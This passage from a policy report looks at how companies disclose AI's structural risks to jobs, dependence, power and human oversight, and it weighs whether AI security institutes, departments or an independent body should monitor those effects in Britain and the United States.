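They also warn that shared responsibility can become an "accountability sink", where so many organisations are responsible that none has to act. Their companion study, *Unmitigated?*, examined what companies say publicly about AI risks. The researchers collected 539 annual reports and other documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They used a language model to search for passages that acknowledged any of the same 24 risks, and people checked the results.

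Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers estimate that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 also acknowledged none. Companies rarely acknowledged the risks closest to the four effects.

| Effect | Closest risk in the study | Acknowledged by the largest 100 | Estimate for the largest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% |
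| Epistemic dependence | Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Power concentration | Power centralization | 0% | 0% |
| Gradual loss of human oversight | Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |

Of the 100 companies that did not mention power centralization, 13 develop general-purpose models, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of those 13 did mention discrimination in their documents. Only companies in the information sector acknowledged a loss of human agency. None of the 21 banks, insurers and other financial firms did, although people may stop checking automated decisions in areas such as lending and insurance.

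A company may address a risk that its annual report omits, or mention a risk and do nothing about it. The sample also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they were not publicly traded when the researchers chose it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to everyone else. A discrimination lawsuit costs a company money, while growing influence over a ministry may bring money in.

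Companies have not broken any rule by leaving these subjects out. The panel considers developers highly responsible for almost every risk, but no law in Britain, the United States or the EU requires them to measure the jobs their models replace or the skills their adult users lose, or to report how much governments depend on them. The European code of practice goes furthest, but it leaves each company to judge whether its own models concentrate power.

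The gap in government duties varies by effect. Britain has given the AI Economics Institute the duty to measure the effect on jobs, but doesn't require any minister to respond. American states that require layoff notices have placed the duty on employers, as the panel member with the solar panels would prefer. The panel rated governments as highly responsible for addressing adults' dependence on AI and companies' political power, but no public body has a specific duty to address either.

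The law comes closest to matching the panel's view on human oversight, because data protection law and the EU's AI Act both place duties on identifiable organisations. But the panel put most responsibility on the developers of general-purpose models, while the Act's rules on human oversight fall mainly on the company that supplies a particular high-risk system, such as a tool for assessing benefit claims, and on the office that uses it. If that company built its tool on another developer's model, that developer may have no duty to find out whether anyone still reads the claim files.

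## Should the security-focused institutes take these effects on?

Where no public body has to measure an effect, a government could give the job to its AI institute. The institutes in Britain and the United States already employ people who understand the technology, and they test models that few others outside the companies have seen. But a legislature has four main options:

1. widen the existing institutes' remits;
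2. create a separate institute for each effect;
3. give an existing department a legal duty to monitor an effect and report on it;
4. set up one independent body that reports to the legislature.

It could also decide that ordinary labour, competition and education policy is enough.

### What a wider remit would gain and cost

The institutes' main advantage is access to unreleased models. Before any law firm can buy a new model, an institute might find that it can do most of a paralegal's tasks. It might also measure how far a company's internal models are ahead of those on sale, which competition authorities can't see.

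The institutes also have skilled staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with recruiting technical experts into government for less than industry would pay them. A new body would have to recruit from the same small group of experts and win the trust of the same companies.

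Widening the remit would partly formalise work that the British institute already does. The AI Security Institute says its purpose is to understand the "capabilities and impacts" of advanced AI, and its home page features its persuasion experiments beside a study of cyberattacks. If ministers wrote this work into the remit, a later director could not quietly drop it.

However, early access is less useful for slow effects than for sudden ones. The American framework provides for access up to 30 days before release. A month's warning could let an electricity company repair its software before attackers get a new model, but it makes little difference to a change in hiring that takes three years.

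The British institute has no legal right to access new models, so its access is also insecure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days. A wider remit might make companies less cooperative, because a developer benefits when a tester finds a security flaw before criminals do but gains much less when the tester reports that its product makes junior staff redundant.

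Money is a bigger obstacle in the United States than in Britain. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the American centre's funding at about $15 million in the 2026 financial year. It estimates that a basic version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and that carrying out everything in the president's AI Action Plan would take $84 million. Those tasks concern security, technical standards and competition with other countries. By that estimate, the centre has less than a fifth of the money it needs for its present work, before adding any work on jobs or dependence. The president's 2027 budget request of $27 million would pay for little more than the basic version.

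A common objection is that the institutes know little about social science. This is only partly right in Britain, where the institute has run experiments on persuasion. But experiments on individuals differ from labour economics, competition law or the study of how offices work. To find out whether benefits officers still read their files, for example, the institute would need people who know how to inspect a caseload.

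Those who want the institute to do more also disagree about what it should do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff but want it to support Britain's AI assurance industry. They acknowledge that this would take a deliberate political decision to widen its mandate. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Ayesha Bhatti proposed that ministers turn it into an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using AI. If ministers reconsidered the mandate, work on the four structural effects would have to compete with these proposals for staff and money.

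Even a well-funded institute with a wider remit could take only partial responsibility for these effects. It could measure and report them, but it could not pay for retraining or order a company to open its cloud service to rivals. It is also unclear whether it should have such powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept.

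### The work that Britain sent elsewhere

Britain has already tried leaving social effects to other teams. When Peter Kyle renamed its AI institute in February 2025, the most prominent critic was the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI benefit society. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, by the journalist Mark Say, quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director, Michael Birtwistle, who feared that the government's main AI body would now deal with "a far narrower set of concerns and risks". Birtwistle said AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment still needed to be understood, and he thought it was unclear whether the government had any plan to address such harms outside the renamed institute.

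Each side claimed public support. Birtwistle called the narrowing "out of step with what the public wants and expects", while Kyle (2025) wrote to the Commons science committee that it "brings us into line with public expectations". Kyle gave no evidence for this in the letter.

Responding to the criticism for the government, Kyle told Parliament that his department addressed bias and discrimination "in other places", namely the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance.

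The Fairness Innovation Challenge ended in March 2025, at most five weeks after Kyle mentioned it. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the science department launched it in 2023 and gave just over £465,000 to four projects. That is about 0.7 per cent of the AI Security Institute's annual funding.

The four projects were useful, and each found some bias in the systems it examined. Coefficient Systems, a software company, gave language models sets of nearly identical CVs under different names and had them rank the candidates. One model favoured Black candidates for a human resources job and Asian candidates for a software engineering job, so a single overall score could have hidden its bias. However, testing funded by a grant scheme ends when the scheme's money runs out.

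The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which had led much of the work on AI assurance, no longer existed as a separate team when Kyle replied to his critics. In January, the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) had announced that its public-sector work would move to the Government Digital Service, its assurance work to a unit promoting AI's economic opportunities, and its research on public attitudes to a third team. The unit had employed about 33 people. Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025) records that in October an MP or peer asked how many staff now did equivalent work. The minister, Ian Murray, replied that the department had integrated the unit's functions into other teams, but he gave no number.

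Spending on assurance then rose. In September 2025 the department announced an £11 million fund for new ways of checking AI systems. The fund focuses on eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy, and OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed it as active in July 2026. The January announcement had also promised an advisory panel on responsible AI. Seventeen months later, the panel was still a pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026).

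In July 2026, the prime minister abolished the department that had promised to do all this. The government moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office and the Government Digital Service to the culture department, according to its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and create uncertainty, and said it was hard to see the reason for this one. The department had also housed the AI Economics Institute, as the Institute of Directors' *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here* points out, and that institute was barely a month old.

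Kyle was right that the programmes existed, and the government later spent more on assurance. But Birtwistle had good reason to doubt there was a plan, because one programme was about to end, the other became largely a way to support an industry, and Kyle did not require anyone to report whether the harms were growing.

### Does a narrow remit protect an institution?

Supporters of a narrow remit can argue that it helps an institute survive. Politicians of most parties want protection from terrorists and hackers, but they disagree about bias, redundancy pay and the power of large companies. Recent events fit this argument. The British institute kept its core work when Labour replaced the Conservatives, as did the American one when Donald Trump returned to office. By contrast, Trump rescinded the order that had called for a report on AI and the labour market, and Britain broke up its responsible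 technology unit.

These cases have other explanations, though. The British institute had far more money than the responsible technology unit, and scarce experts whom no minister would want to lose. Nor has a narrow remit kept the institute out of politics. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) interprets Britain's turn towards security as a move to align with American priorities. If that was the purpose, the turn gave the institute limited protection, because the White House interrupted its access to American models 19 months after the renaming.

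The best-known closure is that of the Office of Technology Assessment, which the US Congress created in 1972 to study the physical, economic, social and political effects of technology. The office produced about 750 reports and papers before a new Republican majority ended its funding in 1995. Graves (2018), in *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress*, attributes this to the party's promise to "Cut Congress First", and the Harvard Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) also calls the saving largely symbolic. Opponents mainly argued that the office duplicated other bodies' work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, and some thought it slow, biased or useful to only a few members. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, notes that members had worried about duplication when they first debated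 the office. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) instead attributes the closure to the office's neutrality, which left it with few enemies but no group determined to save it. Party loyalty does not fully explain the closure, because the Democratic senator Harry Reid was a strong critic and several votes on saving the office were close, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Office of Technology Assessment*.

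Two similar offices in Europe have lasted. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has advised MPs and peers since 1989, and Germany's parliament has had a technology assessment office since 1990. Both cover subjects from energy to medicine. Denmark, however, stopped funding its Board of Technology as a public body in 2012, and the board continued as a private foundation. An office with a broad remit can therefore survive, though neutrality doesn't guarantee that it will. A few cases from different political systems can't show how much safer a narrow remit would have made any of these offices.

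The US Congress closed the office without repealing the law that created it, so a body can keep its legal basis and still have no staff. A legislature that wants lasting work on AI's effects has to protect the budget for that work as well as the legal duty to do it.

### Placing the duty outside the institutes

The options differ most in the data and powers they would bring.

| Option | Cost | Access to data | Expertise | Legal power |
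|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider remits for the AI institutes | New staff on top of existing budgets, which are already too small in the United States | Unreleased models, by voluntary agreement; little about employers or public offices | Strong on models and experiments, weaker on labour markets and administration | No power to act on the four effects |
| A separate institute for each effect | Probably the highest, as each needs its own staff and management | Each makes its own agreements unless the law gives it a right to data | The deepest in each subject | None without new legislation |
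| A legal duty on an existing department | Probably the lowest, where official surveys already exist | Tax records and compulsory surveys | Knows the policy field but needs AI specialists | The department's own powers and budget |
| One independent body reporting to the legislature | About $17.5 million a year for 50 experts at American rates | Needs a legal right to public and company records | Broad, with outside specialists for each subject | Can demand answers if the law allows, but cannot change policy |

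Staff at a separate institute, such as Britain's AI Economics Institute, can spend all their time on one subject. That institute's latest award, £23 million, is a rough guide to the cost. Three more awards of that size would total £69 million, slightly more than the AI Security Institute receives in a year, although the £23 million may cover several years. Each institute would also have to ask the same few companies for data, and none would be responsible for the links between the effects.

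A legal duty on a department is the only option that could meet all four conditions by itself. The minister would have the figures, the money and the powers, and would have to explain the result. A duty also lasts longer than a promise. British Acts usually place duties on "the Secretary of State" rather than on a named department, so the duty passes to another minister when a government reorganises.

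But ministers who report on the results of their own policies have an obvious reason to choose flattering indicators, so the law would have to name the indicators or let an independent statistical office choose them. A department would also be the wrong body to handle power concentration if its own dependence on a supplier contributed to it.

An independent body could avoid that conflict and follow all four effects together. The estimate in the table uses the Institute for Progress's figure of about $350,000 a year per technical expert, including overheads. The estimate is much more than Congress has been willing to pay. In 2019 the House of Representatives voted $6 million to restart the Office of Technology Assessment, enough for about 17 such experts, but the final budget left the money out.

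Congress has instead built up technology assessment inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO). According to the Congressional Research Service, the GAO completed 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, about one a year. The closed office had produced more than 30 documents a year, though many were short papers. Moving the work into a larger body kept it going, but on a much smaller scale.

Britain's Climate Change Committee is a closer model. It is independent and reports to Parliament every year on progress in cutting emissions, and the government must publish a response. It can't build infrastructure or raise taxes, so ministers remain responsible for policy. Copying it for AI would be harder because AI's structural risks, unlike emissions, have no agreed unit or legal targets. The committee also has limited political protection, since the Conservatives promised in 2025 to repeal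 the Act that created it.

The best arrangement for most of these effects is therefore a department with a legal duty and an independent body that checks its figures. The AI institutes don't need to take responsibility for these effects, but they should contribute tests that only they can run, such as comparisons between released and unreleased models.

### When ordinary policy may be enough

Some effects may not need a body specifically responsible for them. A call-centre worker who loses her job needs an income, and perhaps retraining, whether AI or a recession was the cause. A government can provide both without proving the cause, which avoids the problem that made New York's layoff forms fail. A competition authority can require a cloud company to let customers leave without deciding how much of the company's power comes from AI, and an education ministry can hold exams without computers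 whatever pupils use at home.

The history of technology gives this view some support. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they regard as "normal" technologies even though they transformed society. Governments created special regulators for electricity mainly to control its supply and price, and left its effects on workers largely to general labour law. Besides needing a budget, a new body also competes for experts whom existing regulators need.

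The argument is convincing where a capable body already covers the subject, as with unemployment or market power. It is much weaker for public decisions that nobody checks any more, since no ordinary field of policy covers those across government. It also assumes that ordinary policy works well. Where it doesn't, as with Britain's support for people who retrain, AI could make an existing weakness much worse.

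Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions must change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI could transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the models' capabilities. They criticise both those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and those who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient.

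Kapoor and colleagues want a range of defences rather than relying mainly on making models safe. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. For a benefits office, resilience could mean keeping enough trained staff to decide claims if its AI failed. They have founded a non-profit laboratory to study, among other things, how AI disrupts labour markets and how to reform institutions.

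If they are right about the pace of change, much of the important evidence will come from hospitals, employers and public offices. That strengthens the case for reforming the bodies that already deal with those organisations, rather than giving the work to institutes that mainly test models. That pace would also give governments some time, although slow institutions can waste it. A non-profit can study the reforms, but it can't compel an employer to supply data or a minister to reply.

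Evidence could still change the choice between these options. The case for wider remits would be stronger if tests of unreleased models predicted social effects. To check this, an institute could publish a list of occupations in which it expected vacancies to fall, then see a year later whether the list was more accurate than a forecast based only on job advertisements. The AI Economics Institute will provide evidence about separate institutes. If it publishes findings that embarrass ministers or AI companies and still keeps its access to data, its design will be worth copying.

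California's quarterly reports on job displacement, due from 2027, will test whether a legal duty to report leads anyone to spend money or change a rule. Evidence that the effects reinforce one another would strengthen the case for an independent body that tracks all of them. Such evidence might be that the ministries that cut the most staff had also stopped checking AI's decisions. If people who lose jobs to AI find new work as quickly as people who lose jobs for other reasons, and at similar pay, employment services can probably deal with displacement without a body specifically responsible for it.
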